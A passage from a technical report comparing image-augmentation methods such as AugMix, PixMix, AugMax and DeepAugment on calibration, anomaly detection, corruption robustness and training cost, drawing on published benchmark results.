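| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63% | 1.88 |
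| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43% | 1.49 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 2.19 |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40 |
| TorchVision's newer recipe | 80.92% | 41.27 |

PixMix does improve calibration over ordinary training. The PixMix network trained for 90 epochs has the lowest calibration error of all the augmentation methods in the study, but it beats AugMix by only 0.4 points, and the PixMix network trained for longer does worse than AugMix. Calibration on clean ImageNet photographs is therefore not a reason to choose either method over the other.

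The choice between them matters far less than avoiding a recipe that badly distorts confidence. The TorchVision recipe, which combines Mixup, CutMix and other regularisation, has a calibration error of 41 points. Most of that error must come from underconfidence, because a network that is right 81% of the time can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average. Temperature scaling with T below 1 would raise its confidence.

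### Anomaly detection and Outlier Exposure

The calibration tests use only pictures from the known classes. For anomaly detection, Hendrycks and colleagues report these average AUROC scores, where higher is better:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| AugMix | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4 | 90.3 | – |

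Outlier Exposure trains directly for this task. Besides its labelled photographs, the network receives a separate collection of known outliers and learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees one. The loss is

classification loss on the photographs + α × L(q, u)

where q is the network's set of probabilities for an outlier, u assigns the same probability to every class (1% each on CIFAR-100), L is the classification loss with u in place of a label, and α sets the weight. The outliers used in training differ from the anomalies in the test.

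PixMix comes within 1.4 points of this specialised method on both CIFAR sets without needing outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found this surprising because PixMix trains the network to give strange-looking images a normal label, which might be expected to make anomalies look more normal.

One possible explanation is that PixMix mixes the same fractals into photographs of every class, so the fractals carry no information about the label. A network trained this way may learn to assign low confidence to patterns with no object in them. If so, PixMix should detect such patterns very well, but photographs of unfamiliar objects much less well.

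### The average hides a weakness on real images

The only breakdown by type of anomaly in the PixMix paper fits that prediction. It uses a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network for ten more epochs with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure and obtained these AUROC scores:

| Anomalies | Original network | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
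|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise (pixels take one of two values) | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| 69 other kinds of scene (Places69) | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
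| Average of the four real sets | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

PixMix detects the three synthetic sets perfectly, and those sets account for 84% of its overall improvement. On real images, it gains 6.5 points over the original network, about half of Outlier Exposure's gain. The real-image scores, 78.4 for PixMix and 85.3 for Outlier Exposure, are the more useful comparison because a camera is much more likely to photograph an unknown object than to produce an image of random blobs.

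The synthetic sets may also account for PixMix's narrow lead over AugMix on ImageNet, where the average again covers seven sets, three of them synthetic. If PixMix again scores 100 on those three, it must average 75.0 on the other four. AugMix would then do better on the real images if it averaged below 96.5 on the synthetic sets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't publish the ImageNet scores for each set, so the 1.5-point lead is not evidence that PixMix is better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

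### Why anomalies close to the known classes are hard

All three networks in the table fail on Places69. Its pictures show scenes, as the training pictures do, so both contain walls, trees and skies. Researchers call such pictures "near anomalies" and those that differ more obviously "far anomalies".

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that an ordinary classifier often lacks the information to recognise near anomalies because it learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their internal features overlapped, and a detector based on feature distances reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

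Detectors that use the network's confidence can also flag a normal image as an anomaly because its label is ambiguous. A photograph that contains both a desk and a lamp, for example, is normal but has two defensible labels. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with real anomalies, these detectors reached an AUROC of only about 60%.

The original Places365 network did worse than chance at detecting blobs and Rademacher noise. But noise differs from photographs in obvious ways, so a small change in training can fix this failure. Telling an unfamiliar scene from a familiar one requires finer distinctions, which mixing in fractals does not teach.

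### OpenOOD reverses the order of AugMix and PixMix

OpenOOD is a public benchmark for anomaly detectors. In its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), PixMix scored 93.1% on near anomalies for CIFAR-10, the best result of any method. That version used one training run per method, and some methods that train on outliers had seen the same categories that appeared in the test.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tightened these rules and added tests on the full ImageNet. The normal pictures are 45,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The near anomalies are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected pictures. The far anomalies are plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. None of the five anomaly sets consists of synthetic noise.

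They combined each trained network with several detectors. The simplest uses the highest class probability as a sign that the picture is normal. ReAct first clips unusually strong signals inside the network, while ASH removes many of the weaker signals and rescales the rest. Each cell gives the AUROC for near and then far anomalies:

| Training | Highest probability | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
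| Ordinary | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |

AugMix beats both PixMix and ordinary training in all six comparisons, and with ASH it has the best near-anomaly score of any method tested. PixMix's own paper reports a six-point gain on ImageNet, but here the gain is less than one point with the simplest detector. On far anomalies, PixMix scores 2.1 points below ordinary training with ReAct and 3.6 points below it with ASH.

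The PixMix network is evidently the one that Hendrycks and colleagues released, since its accuracy matches theirs. The smaller gain therefore comes from different anomalies and detectors, not from faulty retraining. The AugMix network is more accurate than the one in the PixMix paper and was probably trained with the consistency loss, so AugMix's better results may partly reflect a better version of the method.

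Zhang and colleagues got similar results in a smaller test with 200 ImageNet classes, where they trained each ResNet-18 three times. With the simplest detector, PixMix scored 82.15 on near anomalies, below both AugMix (83.49) and ordinary training (83.34). It beat AugMix only on far anomalies with ASH, by 95.01 to 94.66.

Outlier Exposure reached 84.84 on near anomalies in this test but only 89.02 on far ones, below ordinary training (90.13) and PixMix (90.23). It helps most when the training outliers resemble later anomalies. Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the full ImageNet because they had difficulty finding outliers that did not overlap with the test anomalies. PixMix and AugMix have the advantage of not needing a collection of outliers.

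Temperature scaling is a strong alternative here too. With 1,000 classes, it can change which of two pictures has the higher top probability, because the result also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability. Applying it to the ordinary ImageNet network, without retraining, raised the simplest detector's scores to 77.14 and 87.56, both higher than PixMix's scores with that detector.

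### A broader test with 21 detectors

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each of their 56 networks. Their eight anomaly sets include the five from OpenOOD v1.5, handwritten digits, simple pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. They report the share of anomalies that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal pictures, so lower is better.

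| Training | Anomalies accepted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.05% |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 40.78% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 44.60% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 46.45% |
| Mixup | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 58.89% |

PixMix is again worse than ordinary training on average, even though this test includes synthetic images, and AugMix is slightly better. The AugMix and 90-epoch PixMix networks are evidently those from OpenOOD v1.5, so the study extends the earlier result to more detectors and anomalies but doesn't repeat the training.

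Training longer with PixMix raised accuracy but worsened anomaly detection. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern across all 56 networks: detection improved with accuracy until accuracy reached the ordinary network's level, then declined slightly. Among networks trained with augmentations, they found little or no correlation between calibration error and detection. For example, the 90-epoch PixMix network had a lower calibration error than the AugMix network but accepted more anomalies.

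The averages also hide large differences between detectors. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than twice as much as the choice of network alone. Detectors such as ReAct depend on the patterns that ordinary training produces in a network's internal signals. With a CutMix network, for example, the share of anomalies that ReAct accepted rose from 16.75% to 58.51%. PixMix may disturb these patterns too, which would explain its losses with ReAct and ASH. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or broader statistics of the internal signals. Whatever the cause of these losses, anyone who adopts PixMix should choose the detector again afterwards.

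### Do robustness and anomaly detection conflict?

A robust classifier should recognise a dog in fog as a dog, but a detector that flags everything unusual would reject the same picture. Li and colleagues argue that developers must decide which behaviour they want, because training a network to ignore fog also removes the signal that a detector could use to notice it. The two goals need not conflict if the detector is meant to accept the dog in fog and reject only animals that belong to none of the classes.

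Zhang and colleagues tested this combined aim by adding corrupted photographs, renditions and a newer set of ordinary photographs to the normal pictures. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near anomalies because they mistook many altered but familiar objects for unknown ones. The table gives three detectors' scores on near and far anomalies. GradNorm uses the network's gradients, and SHE compares a picture's internal features with stored patterns for each class.

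| Training | Highest probability | GradNorm | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 61.21 / 83.04 |
| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 69.66 / 83.06 |
| PixMix | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 65.02 / 77.03 |

AugMix and PixMix classified the normal pictures about equally well (57.5% and 57.3%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary training), but every detector performed better with AugMix than with PixMix. AugMix's 8.45-point gain on near anomalies with SHE suggests that robustness and detection can improve together. PixMix improved both with the simplest detector but lost 13.5 points on far anomalies with GradNorm. The benefit of augmentation also depends on the kind of picture. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) tested satellite and aerial images and found that augmentations including AugMix helped only with certain changes in the images.

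Outlier Exposure may have a larger drawback. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and found that it lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. They attribute this to teaching the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such drop on CIFAR-10-C, where error was 25.1% with Outlier Exposure and 26.4% without it. The two groups used different networks and outlier photographs, so the effect may depend on these choices. Even in Hendrycks and colleagues' results, Outlier Exposure reduced the error only slightly, while PixMix cut it to 9.5%.

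Whether AugMax improves calibration or anomaly detection remains open. Wang and colleagues reported robust accuracy and mCE, which do not measure either, and OpenOOD v1.5 and the study of 56 networks do not include AugMax. Its training images resemble AugMix's, but its DuBIN layers change the internal signals that many detectors rely on, so AugMix's good detection scores may not apply to it.

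## What the methods cost to run

Training a classifier uses a GPU, which does nearly all the arithmetic, and a CPU, which loads and alters the images. AugMax mainly needs more GPU time, and the consistency loss needs more GPU memory. AugMix also adds work for the CPU, while DeepAugment needs disk space and a long preparatory run.

### Training time

Wang and colleagues timed four ways of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The last column scales their times to the 90 epochs of their ImageNet recipe.

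| Training | Seconds per epoch | Relative to ordinary training | Relative to AugMix | GPU-hours for 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,669 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 66.7 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 90.6 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 1.97 | 1.45 | 131.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 37,162 | 13.92 | 10.26 | 929.1 |

On one such GPU, AugMax takes five and a half days, ordinary training just under three, and adversarial training almost 39.

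In measured training time, AugMax takes 1.45 times as long as AugMix, less than the number of passes through the network would suggest. Both methods train on three versions of each photograph, and a full five-step search for mixing weights sends a picture through the network about five more times, which would make the ratio about 2.7. Early stopping probably explains much of the difference. Even after training, this ResNet-18 mislabels about a third of clean ImageNet photographs, so many searches must end after one step. A more accurate network would need longer searches, which would raise the ratio. Early stopping saves time only if the program removes finished pictures from the batch, because otherwise the GPU keeps processing them until the slowest search ends.

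On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues allow ten steps, but their test suggests that five are enough. A Wide ResNet 40-2 reached a robust accuracy of 90.49% with five steps and 90.67% with ten, a difference about as large as the variation between their training runs. They also tried continuing each search until the network had mislabelled the picture two or three times. This takes longer, and accuracy fell to 90.38% with two mislabellings and 90.21% with three.

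The figure for adversarial training is harder to apply elsewhere because Wang and colleagues do not give the number of attack steps. The AugMix paper also gives a figure of about ten times the compute of normal training, but an attack with fewer steps would need less.

Hendrycks and colleagues say PixMix adds little computation but publish no timings. The network processes one image per training photograph, so GPU time per epoch should match ordinary training.

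The number of epochs matters as much as the time per epoch. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 180 epochs. At the speed in the table, that would take 181 GPU-hours for a ResNet-18, more than a 90-epoch AugMax run. PixMix's 90 epochs don't include the starting network's earlier training, but a developer can download that network instead of training it.

### Memory

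During training, the GPU stores every layer's output for each image in the batch, because these outputs are used to calculate the weight updates. The consistency loss uses three versions of each photograph, so a batch of 256 photographs becomes 768 images. Computing the loss for a photograph requires the predictions for all three versions, so the GPU normally keeps their layer outputs in memory at the same time.

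Total memory nearly triples because the layer outputs triple, and they take many gigabytes for a large batch. The weights do not triple, but a ResNet-50 has only 25.5 million of them, which take about 0.1 GB at four bytes each, or about 0.3 GB with the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The PixMix paper gives the increase as at least threefold, which seems slightly too high.

PixMix has no consistency loss, so it needs no more GPU memory than ordinary training. AugMax needs about as much as the full version of AugMix, since its consistency loss compares the clean photograph, an AugMix picture and the AugMax picture. AugMax's search for adversarial mixing weights adds little to peak memory use, because it runs before the training pass and can discard the layer outputs after each step. The search also needs the original and the three altered copies of each photograph kept unmixed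 on the GPU, which takes about 0.6 GB for 256 ImageNet photographs.

If the full batch does not fit in memory, the program can process a third of the photographs at a time, each with all three versions, and add up the gradients before updating the network's weights. This does not save time, and batch normalization then computes its statistics from fewer pictures.

The consistency loss doesn't require expensive hardware. A training script on Hugging Face includes a recipe for a ResNet-50 with this loss and another augmentation method, RandAugment. Its developer trained the network on two old GTX 1080 Ti cards, which have 11 GB of memory each, and reached 79.04% accuracy on ImageNet, though training "took a while", according to the notes.

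### When the ordinary processor sets the pace

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast AugMix's up to nine operations per image with PixMix's average of two. This compares a maximum with an average, and counts only one AugMix picture per photograph. The following table counts standard operations, such as rotating or posterizing, on the same basis for each method:

| Method | Average per photograph | Maximum |
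|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 1.5 | 5 |
| AugMix without the consistency loss | 6 | 9 |
| AugMix with the consistency loss | 12 | 18 |

PixMix runs two mixing rounds on average, which together contribute one altered copy of the image, and the coin toss at the start adds half an operation, for an average of 1.5 operations per training image. AugMix's three chains average two operations each, and its consistency loss requires two augmented versions of each image, for an average of 12 operations. IPMix keeps the three chains, so its load is probably closer to AugMix's than to PixMix's.

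PixMix instead takes extra time to load a second picture. Reading, decompressing and shrinking a large fractal can take as long as loading the photograph. The program can avoid this by keeping the mixing set in memory. Uncompressed, all 18,930 pictures take 3.7 GB at 256 by 256 pixels and 58 MB at CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels.

Whether the extra work slows training depends on the machine. The ordinary processor prepares the next batch while the GPU trains on the current one, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

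photographs per second = the smaller of G and n/c

Here G is the number of photographs the GPU can train on per second, n is the number of processor cores, and c is the time in seconds that one core needs to prepare a photograph.

Suppose the GPU can handle 1,000 photographs per second and the machine has 16 cores. If ordinary preparation takes a core 0.01 seconds per photograph, the cores can supply 1,600 per second, and the GPU limits the training speed. If AugMix raises the preparation time to 0.03 seconds, the cores can supply only 533 per second, and training takes almost twice as long. A faster GPU would not help, because it would just spend more time waiting for photographs. With a larger network that can handle only 400 photographs per second, the same operations would not slow training.

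This explains why MosaicML gives a wide range for how much AugMix slows training without the consistency loss. Training takes 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model.

Wang and colleagues measured ordinary training at 480 photographs per second and AugMix at 354. If they timed AugMix with its consistency loss, the GPU processed three versions of each photograph, or 1,061 images per second. In that case, the same GPU could have run ordinary training more than twice as fast, and image loading probably limited its speed. On a machine that loads images faster, AugMix with the consistency loss could take close to three times as long as ordinary training, rather than the 1.36 times measured here.

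If training runs considerably faster on artificial data that needs no loading, preparing the images is the bottleneck. Developers can test this on their own machines with a short run. NVIDIA's *EfficientNet for PyTorch with DALI and AutoAugment*, a guide to training one family of networks, includes a setting for it.

Several remedies don't require more cores. The same guide suggests DALI, NVIDIA's library for loading and altering images, which can do some of the work on the GPU. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that stores the training set in a more efficient file format, keeps data in memory and loads it ahead of time. *Refurbish Your Training Data* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) proposes reusing partly augmented pictures. For AugMix, this could mean keeping the altered copies for a few epochs and drawing only new mixing weights, though the training images would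 then vary less.

### Preparing the extra pictures

PixMix needs little preparation. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the mixing set as a download, and one copy serves every later training run.

DeepAugment requires much more computation because it adds about 2.56 million distorted pictures to ImageNet and makes them one at a time. The DeepAugment paper gives no running time. At ten pictures per second, the job would take 71 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 90 epochs of ordinary ResNet-18 training in the table above. The job is easy to divide among several GPUs, and the pictures can be reused.

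The paper doesn't give the storage requirement either, but a recent upload allows a rough estimate. *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026) is a 31.0 GB file of ImageNet pictures already processed with CAE, one of DeepAugment's two networks. The name implies at least two parts. If there are two of equal size, the CAE pictures take 62 GB, and a similar set from EDSR, the other network, brings the total to about 124 GB. The total would be higher if each set were as large as the original ImageNet training photographs, which occupy about 140 GB. A developer would therefore need between 125 and 280 GB in addition to the originals.

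Noise2Net needs no stored copies, but it uses some GPU time in every epoch.

DeepAugment doesn't have to lengthen the training itself. It triples the number of images in an epoch, but in their code instructions Wang and colleagues cut the epochs from 90 to 30 when they add it to AugMax, so the network processes about 115 million images either way.

DiffuseMix and InstructMixup probably need the most compute for preparation, because they use a generative model to edit the training photographs. At one second per edit, editing each ImageNet photograph once would take 356 GPU-hours, nearly three times as long as the 90-epoch AugMax run.

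A developer who needs only a standard ImageNet classifier can use released weights instead of training a model. Hendrycks and colleagues have released ResNet-50 weights for PixMix, DeepAugment, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix, and Wang and colleagues have released their AugMax networks.

### Changes to the network

PixMix, AugMix and DeepAugment work with any image classifier, but AugMax's DuBIN replaces the normalization layers. Even replacing every normalization layer in a ResNet-18 would add only about 4,800 parameters to the network's 11.7 million. The main drawback is that the modified network is not compatible with existing weights.

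An ordinary file of pretrained weights doesn't fit a network with DuBIN layers, because DuBIN stores fewer batch normalization values per layer. In a layer with 64 channels, ordinary batch normalization stores 64 means, 64 variances, 64 scales and 64 shifts. Each of DuBIN's two batch normalizations stores only 32 of each, because instance normalization handles the other half of the channels.

A developer can copy the convolution weights because their shape stays the same. The old values for 32 of the channels can serve as starting values for both batch normalizations. But the pretrained network was not trained with instance normalization, which changes the signals in the other 32 channels, so it needs further training before it is usable. Wang and colleagues provide DuBIN versions of their networks with separate weights. Using two full-width batch normalizations without the instance half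 would make conversion easier, because both could start from the complete set of old values, but it would give up part of AugMax's reported gain.

Unlike the augmentation itself, DuBIN also makes each prediction slightly slower after training. Developers can usually merge a trained batch normalization layer into the preceding convolution, so it adds no extra time. They can't do this with instance normalization, because its statistics differ for every picture.

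Vision transformers usually have no batch normalization to replace, so they need another design, such as the second input token that Rebuffi and colleagues used. It is an open question whether the token works as well with AugMax images.

### What else the GPU-hours of one AugMax run could buy

The 90-epoch AugMax run takes 90 × 5,264 = 473,760 seconds, or 131.6 GPU-hours. The middle column below shows how many epochs each other method could run in that time. The last column estimates the same number for a machine where the GPU never waits for images. The estimate assumes one pass through the network per photograph for ordinary training and PixMix, three for AugMix, and four to eight for AugMax, depending on how soon its searches stop.

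| Training | Epochs at the measured speeds | Epochs if only the GPU limits speed |
|---|---|---|
| AugMax | 90 | 90 |
| AugMix with the consistency loss | 131 | 120 to 240 |
| Ordinary | 177 | 360 to 720 |
| PixMix | probably 131 to 177 | 360 to 720 |
| Standard adversarial training | 13 | depends on the attack |

The middle figure for PixMix is an estimate. With the mixing set in memory, PixMix needs more CPU work than ordinary training but probably less than AugMix. It needs a third of AugMix's GPU work.

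Wang and colleagues trained both AugMix and AugMax for 90 epochs on ImageNet, so AugMax used 41 more GPU-hours. A comparison with equal GPU-hours on their machine would give AugMix about 131 epochs.

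## Comparison with AugMix combined with DeepAugment

PixMix reached an mCE of 65.8 on ImageNet-C in 2021, about 12 points worse than the 53.6 that Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a year earlier in *The Many Faces of Robustness* for a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment and AugMix are easy to combine because DeepAugment saves its distorted images to disk, and AugMix can then process them like any other image.

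### Published ResNet-50 scores

The scores come from three papers, in which the ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6, 76.7 and 78.2. The table therefore also shows how much each method reduces the mCE compared with the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same paper. The errors are percentages, and lower is better for everything except the reduction.

| Training | Source | Clean error | mCE | Reduction in mCE | ImageNet-R error |
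|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Hendrycks and colleagues, *AugMix* | 22.4 | 68.4 | 12.2 | – |
| AugMix | Hendrycks and colleagues, *The Many Faces of Robustness* | 22.5 | 65.3 | 11.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | same | 23.3 | 60.4 | 16.3 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | same | 24.2 | 53.6 | 23.1 | 53.2 |
| AugMix without its consistency loss | Hendrycks and colleagues, *PixMix* | 22.8 | 71.0 | 7.2 | 61.7 |
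| PixMix | same | 22.6 | 65.8 | 12.4 | 60.1 |

The AugMix paper has no ImageNet-R score because that test set came out later. The paper's higher mCE for AugMix probably comes from different software, since the ordinary network's score differs even more between the two papers.

AugMix combined with DeepAugment still reduces error on ImageNet-C by 10.7 points more than PixMix does, and it also has the lowest error on renditions. But its clean error is 24.2%, slightly above the ordinary network's 23.9%, while PixMix lowers clean error to 22.6%.

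Most of the benefit of one method remains when the other is present. Separately, AugMix and DeepAugment lower the mCE by 11.4 and 16.3 points, which would add up to 27.7, and together they lower it by 23.1. The average corruption errors for each group, calculated from the published scores, help explain why:

| Group | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
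| Noise (3 corruptions) | 81.7 | 67.0 | 48.7 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Blur (4) | 80.5 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 56.3 | 78.8 |
| Weather (4) | 69.0 | 64.0 | 58.3 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Digital (4) | 77.5 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 69.3 |
| All except noise (12) | 75.7 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 55.8 | 69.3 |

DeepAugment is 18 points better than AugMix on noise, but AugMix is better on motion blur (59 against 65) and zoom blur (64 against 76). Adding AugMix to DeepAugment therefore helps most on blur, where it improves the result by 12 points. The combination beats PixMix on all 15 corruptions, by 4 points on snow, fog and brightness and by 27 on motion blur.

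PixMix may still be the better choice for detecting anomalies. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 71.7 for training with the EDSR half of DeepAugment, compared with 79.7 for ordinary training and 85.7 for PixMix. Two of the seven anomaly sets are pure noise. A network trained to give noisy-looking pictures ordinary labels may be worse at flagging noise as anomalous, so the low score may not hold for photographs of unfamiliar objects. The paper's tables include neither full DeepAugment nor its combination with AugMix, so they do not show whether adding AugMix would reverse the drop seen with EDSR.

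### Why AugMix scores 71.0 in the PixMix paper

The AugMix network in the PixMix paper started from an already trained ResNet-50 and trained for 90 more epochs without the consistency loss. The original AugMix network trained from scratch for 180 epochs with the loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they omitted the loss for fairness, because it takes so much memory, and note that Mintun and colleagues had also left it out. Omitting it is reasonable for a developer with a small GPU, or in an experiment meant only to compare which altered pictures are better to train on. But it is a poor basis for claiming that PixMix beats AugMix, since the loss is part of the published AugMix method and processing fewer photographs at a time gets around the memory limit.

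Training PixMix with the loss too would have been a fair alternative. The loss doesn't depend on how AugMix makes its images, and it has helped other augmentation methods. Its effect on AugMix alone is clearest on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where Hendrycks and colleagues lowered error from 39.8% to 35.9% by adding it. On ImageNet, the reduced version lowers the mCE by 7.2 points, compared with 11.4 to 12.2 for the full version. The published scores can't show how much of that difference comes from the loss and how much from the shorter training.

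PixMix's reduction of 12.4 points is thus almost the same as full AugMix's. This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's outside test, in which PixMix led by only one to two points of accuracy. Without the noise corruptions, AugMix leads instead, lowering the average corruption error by 10.8 points compared with PixMix's 8.7, each relative to the ordinary network in its own paper.

The missing loss matters even more for consistency. On ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and colleagues report a mean flip rate of 37.4 for full AugMix, down from 57.2 for ordinary training. The PixMix paper reports 52.7 for the reduced AugMix and 51.1 for PixMix. A difference in test software is unlikely to explain this gap, because Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, got 37.6 from a publicly available AugMix network. Full AugMix's predictions are therefore much more stable than PixMix's, with a flip rate almost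 14 points lower.

### Does DeepAugment imitate the test noise?

Two papers by Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about whether DeepAugment has an unfair advantage on ImageNet-C. *The Many Faces of Robustness* describes DeepAugment's alterations as disjoint from the test corruptions, but *PixMix* sets EDSR apart with other noise-based methods because they may overlap with the test.

The scores partly support the objection. Noise makes up a fifth of the corruptions but accounts for about 40% of DeepAugment's improvement over ordinary training. The share is 32% for DeepAugment combined with AugMix and 44% for PixMix, so a rule that excludes DeepAugment for this reason should also exclude PixMix.

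On the twelve corruptions other than noise, the combination averages 55.8 and PixMix 69.3. The combination's lead, 13.6 points before rounding, is larger than its lead over all 15 corruptions. Adjusting for the different ordinary networks lowers it to about 11 points. DeepAugment may benefit from resembling noise, but that does not explain why the combination is ahead.

DeepAugment's two networks, CAE and EDSR, also show that it is hard to guess from a network's purpose which corruptions its distorted images will resemble. Training with CAE's images alone gives a corruption error of 78 on JPEG compression, compared with 77 for ordinary training, even though CAE was built to compress images. EDSR lowers the JPEG error to 67 and the pixelation error from 77 to 46.

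A direct check would measure the distance between DeepAugment's pictures and the test corruptions. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, measured this distance for AugMix and their own method. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used the features of a separately trained network to compare them with 75 corrupted versions of the same photograph. For each corrupted picture, they recorded the distance to the closest altered version. The average cosine distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the unaltered photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. They did not include DeepAugment, so its resemblance to the test noise is still only inferred from its scores.

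### AugMax with and without DeepAugment

Wang and colleagues tested AugMax alone and with DeepAugment, using a ResNet-18. AugMax here includes the DuBIN layers. The first three columns of scores are for ImageNet and the last two for Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy is in percent, and lower is better only for mCE.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE | Clean accuracy, Tiny | mCE, Tiny |
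|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.83 | 30.91 | 87.47 | 61.64 | 100.00 |
| AugMix | 68.06 | 34.58 | 83.08 | 61.79 | 83.04 |
| AugMax | 67.62 | 35.01 | 82.56 | 62.21 | 80.72 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 65.32 | 45.84 | 69.29 | 59.59 | 78.28 |
| DeepAugment and AugMax | 64.43 | 46.55 | 68.47 | 59.72 | 77.83 |

On ImageNet, adding DeepAugment to AugMix lowers the mCE by 13.8 points. Replacing AugMix with AugMax lowers the mCE by 0.5 points without DeepAugment and by 0.8 points with it. The table lists no repeated runs, so these smaller differences could be due to chance.

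DeepAugment and AugMax both reduce accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, but DeepAugment improves accuracy on corrupted images by much more than it reduces accuracy on clean ones. Adding it to AugMix gains 11.3 points on corrupted images and loses 2.7 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy if more than about 20% of the images are as badly corrupted as those in ImageNet-C. AugMax gains 0.43 points and loses 0.44, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than half the images are that badly corrupted, or more than about 56% if DeepAugment is already in use.

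The results on Tiny ImageNet are more favourable to AugMax, which lowers the mCE by 2.3 points compared with AugMix and slightly raises clean accuracy. The improvement does not depend on the noise corruptions, since AugMax still leads by 2.3 points (80.29 against 82.54) when Wang and colleagues leave them out. But adding DeepAugment to AugMix lowers the mCE by 4.8 points, and when both methods are combined with DeepAugment, AugMax leads AugMix by only 0.45 points. AugMax and DeepAugment therefore seem to provide partly the same protection on this dataset.

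None of these scores can be compared directly with PixMix's 65.8, which was measured on a ResNet-50. DeepAugment with AugMax appears worse at 68.47, but that score is for a ResNet-18, which scores 87.47 with ordinary training, about nine points worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the PixMix paper. DeepAugment with AugMix scores 69.29 on a ResNet-18 and 53.6 on a ResNet-50, which shows how much the network matters. It also improves the larger network by a greater proportion, 30% compared with 21%, though the training settings also differ. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMax would show whether adversarial weights help a larger network more.

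AugMax's lead on smaller images also depends on the AugMix baseline. With a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 62.67% for AugMix and 65.75% for AugMax. When Erichson and colleagues trained a slightly different ResNet-18 with AugMix, it averaged 64.6% over five runs, which would cut AugMax's lead from 3.1 points to 1.2.

### PRIME: a stronger partner for DeepAugment

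Like AugMix, PRIME averages several altered copies with the original, but it uses three families of random transformations in place of operations such as posterizing. The first filters the image, which changes its balance of fine and coarse detail, the second warps it smoothly, and the third remaps its colours. Modas and colleagues draw each transformation from the distribution with the highest entropy for a given strength and smoothness, to avoid favouring any particular distortion.

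The colour transformation shows how a method can protect against noise without adding any. If x is the brightness of a pixel between 0 and 1, the new value is

x + β₁ sin(πx) + β₂ sin(2πx) + β₃ sin(3πx) + …

with random weights β and up to about 500 terms. Black and white stay fixed, because every sine is zero at 0 and 1, but the later terms rise and fall so quickly that nearly identical greys can end up far apart. Take only the hundredth term, with a weight of 0.1. A pixel at 0.500 stays at 0.500, while one at 0.504 moves to 0.599. A smooth grey wall, whose pixels differ by tiny amounts, becomes grainy.

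On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this transformation alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%. DeepAugment's gain on noise may have a similar cause, since its perturbed networks can also turn small differences between pixels into large ones.

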